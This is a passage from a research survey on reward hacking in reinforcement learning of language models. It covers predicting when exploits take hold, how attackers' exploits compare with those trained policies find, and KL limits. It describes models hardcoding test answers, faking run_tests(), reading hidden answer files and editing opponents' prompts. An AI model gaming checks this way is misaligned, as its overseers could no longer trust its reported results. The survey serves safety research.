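A simulation fitted to small models predicted onset better than real runs of the target recipe, because onset varies so much between repeated runs that the median of five is a noisy estimate, while the simulator can average over 100. The two methods were about equally good for early onsets, which matter most to a cautious designer. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had an error of exactly zero under both methods. A run that never reaches onset is counted as reaching it at the last step, so probably no run of this recipe, real or simulated, reached onset. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulation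 and 26.9% for the real runs.

The simulator can also help choose a training recipe. Deng and colleagues used it to pick four ways of ordering the problems, and in real training onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Starting with easy problems made onset earlier. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come last, and correct solutions to them are rare and compete less with hacks. That fits Lyu's finding that exploits took hold only on hard problems. An easy-first pilot could therefore look clean just because it ended before reaching the hard problems.

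The simulator also measures how strongly hacking on one problem spreads to others. By this measure, the grid-colouring problem was the most dangerous in the visible-examples set, though frequency alone would not have identified it. Among the outputs that passed only the visible examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common and obvious hardcoding was much rarer. Hardcoding still took over, probably because a policy can hardcode the examples of any problem, while a wrong algorithm fits them only by luck.

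The main test of the simulator covers only the run_tests() loophole, and both loopholes use the same pool of programming problems. The learned influences belong to particular problems, so the simulator can't predict runs on new ones. A designer also needs a detector that labels each output as a hack or not, and small runs in which the hack appears. The simulator is therefore useful once an attacker has found an exploit, but it can't find unknown ones.

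It also takes extra compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. To estimate the starting probabilities, the researchers sampled 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems. That is about a million outputs, twenty times as many as an average run of the larger model generates, though sampling takes less compute than training and they had to do it only once.

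### Are rare exploits only slow?

If every exploit with a nonzero chance of occurring eventually takes over, a long enough target run will reach everything on the worst-case list. Several results point this way. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tried the run_tests() trick in only 0.09% of its outputs before training, a rate of about one output every four training steps. Without any hint that the trick was possible, it learned it in about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run.

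Khalifa and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the starting tendency to cheat. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 worked examples of the number puzzle, with cheating in 5%, 10% or 20% of them, and then trained the models with reinforcement learning. The models began to hack sooner when more of the examples cheated. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time in all three cases, so for this model the starting tendency affected only how quickly it got there. The two Qwen models levelled off at about 19% and 40% when 5% of the examples cheated, and at 45% to 52% when more did.

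*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that runs without hacking are only slow to find the exploit. It also used the run_tests() trick and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model learned to hack in every run on a hard set of problems, of which it could initially solve 20%, and in 60% of runs on an easier set, of which it could solve 49%. To check whether the remaining runs just needed more time, the researchers extended all the easy runs from 400 steps to 800, but the hacking rates barely changed.

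These policies trained for eight to ten times as many steps as the model in *Steering RL Training* needed to learn the same trick. Most likely, the policy learned to solve enough problems honestly that the trick no longer earned much advantage. If so, an exploit could spread only during a limited window, and a run that got past the window would stay clean unless something reopened it, such as a batch of harder problems. But this is one loophole in one model, and the researchers doubled the length of the run only once.

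How much a doubling proves depends on how the time to onset scales with an exploit's rarity. In Prime Intellect's experiments, when exploits had rates above 1%, one that was half as common took only 3 to 5 more steps to take hold. Lyu and colleagues found that the number of steps was roughly proportional to 1/exposure, so an exploit half as common took about twice as long. In their main runs, an exploit took hold after earning 234 to 804 rewards, at a rate not far above its starting rate. The difference may come from the learning rate, which was a hundred times smaller in Lyu's runs. When each reward changes the policy only slightly, an exploit must earn many rewards before its growth compounds.

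Under Lyu's rule, rarity can put an exploit out of reach in practice. Even if a judge had accepted all 19 natural tricks among the policy's 174,760 outputs, their exposure would have been about 70 times lower than that of any exploit that came first in a main run. An exploit that needed 200 steps at the higher exposure would need about 14,000 at the lower one. Rarity would then only slow the exploit, but a run that ends at step 300 would still stop long before reaching it. The possibility of reaching it later would matter to a designer who plans to train for much longer or with many more outputs per step.

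### When the ranking changes during training

A ranking of exploits made before training describes the starting policy, and the order can change as the policy learns. In four of Lyu's runs, the more frequent exploit of a planted pair came first. In three of them, the other exploit overtook it 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced it by step 300. This follows from the formula for the average advantage. Suppose the judge accepts the first exploit 61% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Once the first exploit fills nearly every group, q is about 0.61, so the first exploit has an average advantage of about zero, while the second gets about +0.6 whenever the policy writes it. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped writing the second exploit, and the first one stayed.

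The exploits that most reliably earn undeserved reward have an advantage later in training, provided the policy still samples them. For longer target runs, designers should therefore rely less on how often an exploit appears at the start of training and give more weight to the grader's worst errors, as in the worst-case view.

Repairing only the first exploit on the list may achieve little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had come first in two of their runs, another took hold 10 and 20 steps later. A designer would have to keep repairing exploits until none left on the list had enough exposure to take hold within the target run.

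The ranking also needs a good estimate of p, which is hard to get when the exploit is rare. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tests importance sampling for this. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit and let the model finish. They weight each success by the probability that the model would write those words itself, divided by the probability that their source would supply them. In principle, this estimates the exploit's true rate without waiting for it to appear on its own.

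The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. The trend in the estimates was more useful, and after two or three checkpoints it perfectly separated the six cases where an exploit type later passed 10% of outputs from the ten where it didn't. That task was easy, because most of the ten came from models trained on unrelated data, and the researchers used fine-tuning on examples of exploits instead of reinforcement learning.

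They also found that the estimates were low because the words they supplied steered the model towards cheating on purpose, while most of its early exploits weren't deliberate. Of the 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 62.5% came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass". The model had tried to solve the problem and happened to write code that fooled the verifier.

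## Do trained policies find the exploits that attackers find?

An attacker that cheats on purpose could easily find different exploits from those a policy finds by accident. How far a designer can rely on a stress test depends largely on how much the two sets of exploits overlap.

### Scoring an attacker's predictions

To measure the overlap, a researcher would attack a reward function, list every exploit the attacker finds, and leave the reward function unchanged. The researcher would then train several policies on it and list the exploits they use. Fixing an exploit before training would make it impossible to tell whether a policy would have used it.

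In an invented example, the attacker finds 20 exploits and the trained policies find 8, with 5 on both lists. The attacker's precision is the share of its exploits that training also found, 5 out of 20, or 25%. Its recall is the share of the trained policies' exploits that the attacker also found, 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Low precision leads to repairs that the target run didn't need. Low recall is usually worse, because the target run then hacks a reward function that passed the stress test.

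Counting exploits equally can mislead. If the three the attacker missed account for 90% of the hacked outputs, the attacker predicted very little of the damage. The scores also need a baseline. If a researcher could find 5 exploits just by reading samples from the untrained policy, and training later reinforced 4 of them, that would give 80% precision and 50% recall, and the attacker would have contributed little beyond it.

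A finite run also misses exploits that a longer one would find. A rare exploit may need more steps to appear, and once one exploit appears in nearly every group of outputs, the others have little room to spread. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a leading trick, another soon replaced it. If longer training in the invented example adds four exploits, three of them already on the attacker's list, precision rises to 8 out of 20, or 40%, and recall to 8 out of 12, or 67%. If none of the four is on the list, precision stays at 25% and recall falls to 42%. Precision measured on a short run is therefore a lower bound, while recall can move either way. The bound may be close to the long-run value in some cases, since doubling the run length barely changed the hacking rates in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

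Listing the trained policies' exploits is difficult. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting wrong outputs that the verifier accepted, so someone has to check a sample of the outputs by independent means. If they look only for the tricks that the attacker reported, the attacker's measured recall will be 100% by construction.

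A published comparison of the specific exploits that attackers and trained policies discover for the same reward is hard to find, and there may not be one. The closest experiments compare success rates, average scores, or the tasks on which wrong outputs earn reward.

### An attacker and an over-trained policy

Bukharin and colleagues ran an attacker and ordinary training against the same reward model. In their simulated setting, where a large reward model's score stands in for true quality, the attacker and the ordinary policy started from the same chat model. The ordinary policy's true quality peaked after 50 steps, but the researchers continued training to step 150.

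The standard measure of success is the one they used on real reward models, with the large model as the judge. The strict measure requires the target's score to be above its average for ordinary responses and the large model's score to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below its own average. The table gives the results on 128 test prompts.

| Source of the responses | Success, standard measure | Success, strict measure |
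|---|---|---|
| Policy trained three times too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary responses with words replaced by synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Responses taken from other prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Adv-RM's attacker | 100% | 100% |

The attacker and the ordinary policy began as the same model but were rewarded for different things. The attacker earned more for text that a second reward model scored very badly, while the ordinary policy had no reason to prefer a bad response to a good one with the same score. A fluent model samples good responses far more often, so the ordinary policy's training mostly reinforced those. A difference in fluency can't explain the gap, because the two policies had the same starting point. The attacker did have some help, since it wrote four responses per prompt and the researchers kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most, but that can't explain a gap this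 large.

This is strong evidence that a policy trained for 150 steps seldom writes what the attacker writes. It gives neither precision nor recall, though, because it compares how often the attacks worked, not which exploits they used. The ordinary policy fooled the target on about ten prompts, and those responses may or may not have used the attacker's exploits. The measure also doesn't count responses that are worse than the policy's best work but still better than an ordinary response, although true quality had been falling since step 50. The policy was clearly exploiting something, but this measure would mostly miss the quirks the researchers describe, such as excessive formatting.

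Their retraining experiment seems to suggest otherwise. After they hardened the reward model on the attacker's responses, new policies improved for two to three times as many steps before they began to hack. The peak barely rose, so the hardening mainly delayed the decline. It is odd that training on the attacker's responses delayed hacking by ordinary policies, which almost never write such text.

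The explanation probably lies in how a reward model learns. Every response shares the same weights, so lowering the score of one text changes the scores of others. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of a text's features, w·f(y). Training on a pair with preferred response c and rejected attack a then changes the score of any third text y by an amount proportional to

(f(c) − f(a)) · f(y).

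Suppose the features are useful content, length and missing punctuation. Let c be (1, 0.5, 0) and a be (0, 1, 1), so that the difference is (1, −0.5, −1). A padded answer with normal punctuation might have values (0.5, 3, 0). Its score falls, because 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, even though it lacks the missing punctuation that made the attack easy to spot. Real reward models are not linear in such simple features, but the mechanism is the same, and it fits the researchers' report that policies trained on the hardened models padded their answers little.

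A comparison method in the same paper supports this reading. It trains the reward model to reject responses taken from other prompts. Those responses never fooled the target in the table above, but Bukharin and colleagues still found the method "quite a strong baseline" for preventing hacking. It was less stable than their own method. Rejected examples can therefore help without being exploits, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the attacker predicted what the policy would do.

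Something similar happened with language-model judges. Zhao and colleagues hardened their judge on 20,000 opening sentences, all in ordinary language and none matching a master key, yet it also learned to reject bare punctuation. The opening sentences account for only part of the improvement. The original 7-billion-parameter model accepted the average key 12.6% of the time. Ordinary training on 160,000 graded answers reduced this to 1.1%, and adding the opening sentences reduced it to 0.1%.

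Fixing one line of a verifier blocks the outputs that depended on that line but leaves the other loopholes open. Repairing a reward model can also close loopholes the attacker didn't find, because its shared weights can spread the repair. An attacker that misses many exploits is therefore less of a problem for a reward model than for a verifier.

### Best-of-n as a forecast of reinforcement learning

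If an attacker can't predict which exploits a policy will use, it might still predict how much true reward the policy will lose. Gao and colleagues tested this indirectly when they ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward models. They fitted a formula to the true reward under each method, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

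Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The starting policy has a reward of zero by definition. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and its training data. Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

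The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The other formula can't hold near zero nats, where its slope is infinite.

In an example with invented constants, the peak is at 6.25 nats for best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) and about 20 nats for reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4). A designer who applied the safe limit from best-of-n to a training run would stop much too early. Best-of-n uses less KL because it only searches around the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the last one produced, and without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

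Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when true reward is plotted against proxy reward instead. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two rewards at first but reached a higher peak of true reward. A designer can therefore use best-of-n to forecast, slightly pessimistically, how much true reward a given gain in proxy reward will bring.

Some of this agreement has a simple cause. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.5. Among outputs chosen for a high proxy score, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

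1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67

points of true reward. Any method that selects on the score loses the other third. But noise of this kind never makes the true reward fall, and Gao and colleagues saw it fall under both methods, so the reward models must also have made systematic errors. Two optimizers could lose the same amount of true reward to different errors, and average scores wouldn't reveal it.

Later work has extended the formulas without settling this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law that also accounts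 for how much preference data trained the reward model. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences. They tested it on best-of-n and on policy tilting, which multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its reward. Both methods reweight the outputs of a fixed policy, so the fit doesn't show that the law holds for a policy that changes at every training step.

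### Errors that the starting policy already makes

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts of where hacking comes from when a program assigns the reward. In one, training is robust to the program's errors, and the policy inherits any hacking from the base model. In the other, training amplifies hacking that was rare at the start. If policies mostly inherit their exploits, the best attacker for a stress test is the untrained policy, and a designer only has to sample it and check the results carefully.

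Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, came closest to testing an audit's predictions against real training. The training tasks were 250 short Python problems, each with about three tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 outputs per task from the base model and ran them against both the original tests and a larger set of about a hundred. Zhang defined a task's leakiness as the share of outputs that failed the larger set, out of those that passed the original tests. Zhang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original tests with GRPO for 400 steps, using five random seeds.

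The audit predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded outputs that failed the larger set of tests was 0.80, and it was 0.81 and 0.70 in repeats with two other small models. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded outputs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Zhang specified this analysis in advance, which makes it more convincing than most results in this area.

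The audit worked because training did little to increase false positives. Their share stayed flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and an extension to 800 steps found no growth. For most of the recurring errors that Zhang examined, the same wrong outputs were about as common among the untrained models' outputs that passed the original tests as they were after training. When a group contains both correct and wrong programs that pass, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the wrong ones. Only about 12% of the groups with any passing output contained nothing but false positives.

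These errors differ from the exploits that spread in other experiments, such as hardcoding or a fake run_tests(), which a policy can reuse on any problem. In the largest recurring case, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed to be wrong were all different, and a search for deliberate hacking found none. Zhang's result therefore supports the first account for ordinary bugs in small models over short runs, but does not rule out the second for tricks that transfer.

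The audit's worst misses were on hard tasks. In three cases, one per model, it found no leakiness on a task where more than half of the rewarded outputs later turned out to be false positives. The base models had passed the original tests in only 1, 4 and 1 of 16 attempts in these cases, so the audit had very few passing outputs to examine.

Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the main model and found that only 47.6% were wrong programs. Most of the rest failed because the larger test set was faulty or strict about a convention. The share of wrong programs had been 68.8% under the first set of rules, and it fell as human reviewers accepted more reasons to excuse a failure. Counting every disagreement between a weak and a strong verifier as an exploit would have roughly doubled the trained policy's list of exploits and wrongly lowered the attacker's apparent recall.

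### Models that cheat only when asked

Most attackers are language models instructed to cheat. To measure how much that instruction matters, EleutherAI wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier, and one secure verifier for comparison. They fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13.

When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without the request, GPT-OSS still exploited the verifier in about 25% of cases, and Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. If the exploits each model uses without being asked are a subset of those it finds when asked, the exploits found on request predict the others with a precision of about 70% for GPT-OSS and less than 15% for Qwen. A designer would have to know which model family the target policy came from before deciding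 how seriously to take the exploits found on request.

However, the test measures how fine-tuned models tend to behave, and reinforcement learning can change that. When EleutherAI trained smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning, hacking rose about five times more slowly than the ordinary reward. Many of the apparent hacks in those runs were genuine but buggy programs that passed because the verifier had too few tests. Qwen's low rate of hacking when not asked to is therefore consistent with its slow learning of hacks in training. This hints that a model's behaviour when not asked to hack predicts more than its behaviour when asked.

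Fine-tuning also revealed exploits that prompting alone did not. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to replace a piece of mocked functionality only after fine-tuning on examples of other exploits. An attacker that relies on prompting could miss such exploits, even when it and the target policy start from the same weights.

### Planted exploits as ground truth

Planting exploits, as EleutherAI did, avoids one of the worst problems in comparing two lists of exploits, which is deciding what belongs on them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text games such as Wordle and Battleship. The agent gets a simulated file system, which in some games hides a file with the answer or source code with a bug it can exploit. In two-player games, the agent can find a file with the opponent's instructions, or one whose contents go into the opponent's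 prompt. A program flags a hack whenever the agent reads, writes or uses the planted material, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions.

The researchers played 21 games with twelve finished models. For four of the models, the table gives the share of three-game sessions in which the model used each kind of exploit.

| Model | Hidden answer | Bug in the game's code | Reading the opponent's prompt | Editing the opponent's prompt |
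|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

Each model had only five sessions per game, so small differences mean little, but large ones would matter to anyone using one model to predict another. A designer who relied on o3's behaviour would have concluded that both prompt files were safe, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used each of them in about a third of its sessions.

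In ten-game Wordle sessions, three models often played several games before they first read the answer file, and after that they almost always read it again. A test that ended after one game would have missed much of this hacking. Telling the models not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and harder games generally increased it.

The program counts any read of the hidden file as a hack, even if the agent opened it routinely and never used it, which may inflate some rates. The more serious limit here is that Roth and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any on the games' rewards. Their design would still suit the missing experiment well. A researcher could plant twenty exploits, run an attacker, train several policies on the same games, and compute precision and recall from the logs without a human judge. The answer would hold for planted exploits, which may be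 easier to reach than bugs that nobody noticed.

### Exploits that training found first

Sometimes a policy finds an exploit first and attackers then extend it. The master keys emerged when a policy trained with Qwen2.5-72B as judge collapsed into writing empty openers. Zhao and colleagues then found a family of related exploits, most of which the policy had never produced, by trying punctuation and translations of "Solution" by hand and searching automatically for phrases with a similar meaning. "Mental process", which is close in meaning to "Thought process:", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of a set of school arithmetic problems.

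At about the same time, another group attacked judges of mathematical answers directly and, according to Zhao and colleagues, concentrated on empty symbols, whereas training had found openers. On the arithmetic problems, the judge from the collapsed run accepted each of the ten keys between 77% and 91% of the time, so its error rate hardly distinguished them. Training most likely settled on openers because a policy often starts an answer with "Solution" and almost never answers with a single colon. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure would predict this, although nobody measured how often this policy produced each key at the start of training.

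*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a second case. In its puzzles, a model sees several trains with different cars, some going east and some west, and must give a rule that explains the direction, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer gave each train the right direction, so a model could pass by listing the trains that go east, without finding any rule. To catch this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, because only a real rule still works after the renaming.

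Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier as its reward and the other with the renaming check. In the first run, the score from the original verifier and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250, so a 200-step pilot would not have shown the gap that followed. The original verifier's score then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The second run had almost no gap.

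Finished models also produced a less obvious form of the exploit. GPT-5 wrote answers that look like rules but are long lists of alternatives, each naming one particular car. A verifier hastily patched to reject plain lists of trains would still accept these answers, but renaming the objects catches both forms.

Neither case shows that an attacker would have failed. An attacker who could read the train verifier would probably have noticed at once that it checks only labels, and the exploit is similar to the hardcoded answers in the grid-colouring problem. It seems that nobody had attacked these graders carefully enough before training on them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* presents fuzzing as a complement to studies like that of Helff and colleagues, but it fuzzed other verifiers, so nobody has tested whether it would have caught this flaw in advance.

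Helff and colleagues also compared finished models on 1,000 puzzles each. GPT-5 used this shortcut to pass 4 puzzles, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano used it to pass 368. GPT-5 mini never used it at its lowest reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Models that the researchers believe were not trained with reinforcement learning on verifiers, including GPT-4o, never used it.

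The two versions of Olmo with 32 billion parameters are the most useful pair for judging predictions. Olmo 3 used no shortcuts, although the paper's abstract names it among the models that did. Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training but more reinforcement learning, used 13. A researcher who had predicted this exploit and then checked for it in Olmo 3 would have recorded a false alarm.

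## Should the search be limited to outputs the policy could produce?

TOMPA, the gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues, does not limit its search to outputs that the policy might plausibly write. Such a limit can save a designer from repairing exploits that the target run would never use. But the policy changes as it trains, so a limit based on what it writes at the start may leave out exploits that become likely only after a few hundred updates.

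### The limit as a constraint

Let π₀ be the starting policy and r(y) the grader's score for an output y. Among outputs that fail the true objective, the attacker looks for the one that

maximizes r(y) subject to π₀(y) ≥ δ,

where δ is the smallest starting probability the designer cares about. Setting δ to zero gives the unlimited search. It is often easier to charge the attacker for improbability than to forbid it, by maximizing

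r(y) + α·log π₀(y).

With this price, an output that is ten times less likely must score 2.3α higher to be equally attractive.

The search can add α·log π₀(y) to the reward, which penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the initial policy π₀. If the target run uses a KL penalty of weight β, its optimal policy π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·e^{r(y)/β}, so the most probable output is the one with the highest r(y) + β·log π₀(y). An attacker that sets α equal to β therefore searches for the wrong output that the fully trained policy would write most often.

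*GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, applies the same formula to pairs of outputs. Suppose one exploit has a starting probability of one in a thousand and scores 4, while another starts at one in ten million and scores 6. With β = 0.5, the trained policy would use the first 183 times as often as the second. With β = 0.2, it would use the second about twice as often as the first. So a designer who loosens the penalty in the target run by lowering β should also loosen the limit on the search.

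The probability floor should apply to classes of texts, not single texts. Even an honest 300-token answer may have a starting probability near e^−300, because the policy could have worded it in many other ways. An exploit can also be written in many ways. For example, all functions that hardcode the visible answers belong to the same class, whatever their variables are called. The designer usually has to estimate the probability of the class by sampling.

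### Fluency caps, KL penalties and shared weights

A fluency cap avoids the problem of length by limiting perplexity, which is e^{−log π₀(y)/n} for a text of n tokens. A cap of 20 would reject nearly all gibberish but let through many rare exploits. In a fluent 200-token answer, a token that the policy would choose once in a million times raises perplexity by only 7%, even if the exploit depends on it. The result also depends on which model is used to measure perplexity. Low perplexity under a general-purpose language model indicates that a text reads like language, but not that this policy would write it in answer to this prompt.

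If the attacker is also a policy being trained, the designer can subtract a KL penalty from its reward, as many training runs for the target policy do. Because the penalty averages over all the attacker's outputs, it barely restricts an exploit that the attacker uses rarely. With a KL budget of 5 nats, an attacker that uses an exploit in half of its outputs can choose one that had a probability of about one in 90,000 before training. If it uses the exploit in only 1% of outputs, that initial probability can be as low as e^−506, about the chance of producing one particular 43-token string by picking tokens at random.

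The attacker can also start from the policy's own weights. It then has the same skills and writing habits, so any exploit it finds in its first few updates is probably close to what the policy already does. This becomes less true as the attacker trains. Bukharin and colleagues started their attacker and an ordinary policy from the same chat model, but the attacker ended up writing text that the ordinary policy almost never wrote. A designer who relies on shared starting weights should record when each exploit first appears and how far the attacker has moved from its starting point by then.

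### Guided decoding

A designer can also limit the attacker one token at a time. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which uses a reward model to steer a language model towards plausible responses that the reward model misjudges.

To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM needs a source of bad responses. It trains a policy on preference data with the labels flipped, so that the policy learns to write what people rejected. At each position, it takes the five tokens that this policy considers most likely. It adds each one to the response so far, scores the partial response with the reward model, and picks the token with the highest value of

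r(partial response) + α·log π(token).

Suppose one candidate token has a probability of 0.4 and brings the score to 1.0, and another has a probability of 0.05 and brings it to 2.0. With α = 0.3, their totals are 0.73 and 1.10, so REFORM picks the less likely token. With α = 0.6, the totals are 0.45 and 0.20, so it picks the more likely one.

Running the same procedure with an ordinary policy and the aim reversed finds good responses that the reward model scores too low. REFORM keeps a bad response if it scores above the original good response, and a good response if it scores below the original bad one. It does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently, because earlier work had found that such pairs influence the reward model most. It then retrains the reward model on the old and new pairs.

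Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on two sets of safety preferences. On average, the retrained reward models withstood added length, repetition and misspelling better than the originals, but did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, drops that are within the noise for 512 test pairs. When they instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Gemini rated policies trained on the retrained model as readable as before and slightly less harmful.

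Bad responses with high scores matter most for a stress test, because training reinforces them. REFORM clearly beat random edits and prompted rewriting at finding underrated good responses, but had no clear advantage at finding overrated bad ones. The researchers attribute this to considering only five tokens at each step. Considering ten or more found more overrated responses but made the text less readable, so they kept the limit at five, accepting less coverage in exchange for more plausible text.

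REFORM's limit is also unusual because it comes from the policy with flipped preferences. A response that is plausible for that policy may be very unlikely for the policy the designer intends to train. Because the search follows the score of the unfinished response, it will probably miss exploits that raise the score only near the end, as TOMPA's longest attacks do.

Pathmanathan and Huang defend limiting the search to outputs the policy could produce. They argue that a reward model can't lead a policy to write strange text that the base policy doesn't already write, because KL penalties and best-of-n both tie the result to the base policy. That is true of best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning it depends on the strength of the KL penalty and the length of the run.

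### Asking the policy to label its own exploits

Designers can also stay close to the policy by changing its instructions. A researcher proposed in 2025 that designers do one reinforcement-learning run with a prompt that tells the model to look for unintended exploits, use any it finds, and write a fixed label and an explanation each time. The designers search the outputs for the label, check which exploits are real, and repair the reward. They can continue the run to look for more exploits. Once no more appear, they start the real run with an ordinary prompt.

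The attacker here is the policy itself, so it can't report exploits beyond its skill and will tend to write the ones it finds in its own style. The proposal includes an optional bonus for each exploit that proves real and a small penalty for each false alarm. The researcher warned that the method was barely tested and had worked in a single environment.

Commenters objected that the model would label only exploits it has to reason about. A model can learn to flatter users without thinking of flattery as a strategy, much as people use hand gestures without noticing. If the model already flattered users before training, it would have no reason to mention the habit. The researcher suggested asking the model to rate how unintended each strategy is, but agreed that human feedback would be harder, since designers who learn that raters reward flattery can't simply correct the raters' judgments.

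There seems to be no published test of the whole procedure, from labelled run to repair to real run, and experiments on parts of it give mixed support. EleutherAI's Qwen models were very slow to hack without a prompt that asked for hacks, so such a prompt can save a great deal of training. But most of the early exploits that EleutherAI examined in its fine-tuning experiments showed no sign of deliberate cheating. This fits the commenters' objection, because a model that doesn't know it is cheating can't label the cheat. Prompts can also slow the search, since Prime Intellect's larger model took longer to find the planted word when its prompt allowed it to optimize for any scoring pattern.

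### When a KL limit gives no protection

Designers who ignore implausible exploits usually assume that the KL penalty in the target run will keep the policy away from them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this assumption can fail. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the proxy's distribution under the starting policy is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward of these policies can be no better than the starting policy's.

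The reason is that an exploit with an enormous score needs to appear only rarely to raise the average. Suppose the errors follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. If a policy moves a small share of its outputs, 10/t, into the region where the error is above a threshold t, the average error rises by about 15 whatever the threshold, but the KL divergence keeps falling as t grows. For comparison, the last column shows the largest rise that the same divergence could produce if the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

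| Threshold t | Share of outputs moved above it | KL divergence, in nats | Rise in average error, heavy-tailed | Largest rise, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.05 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.04 |

With normal errors, a rise of 15 would need 37.5 nats.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Under the starting policy, an error above 1,000 has about a one-in-a-billion chance, so a target run of 2 million outputs would have roughly a 0.2% chance of sampling one if the policy never changed. Kwa and colleagues also say that the result of training depends on its dynamics, and that these low-KL policies are only one of many families that score well. They still think a cap on KL would probably lead to policies with little true reward,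 because once the proxy reward is large, the policy gains more by making its rare hacks more severe than by keeping its other answers good.

To test whether real graders have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models. The score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for a high-scoring text. A policy that wrote the best one in 1% of its outputs would have been 13.35 nats from Llama 2, their starting policy, and would have gained only about 0.02 in average reward. But they tested only two reward models and one search method, and TOMPA later found far larger scores on another reward model.

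Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. In their example without independence, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the grader makes errors only on answers whose quality is between −1 and 1. These errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. An answer that scores 10 is far more likely to be a mediocre one with an error of about 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, than one whose quality is 10 standard deviations above average. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore eventually yields mediocre answers.

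Some researchers propose changing the limit instead of the grader. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence,

D_a(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(a − 1) · log E_{y∼π} [ (π(y)/π₀(y))^{a−1} ].

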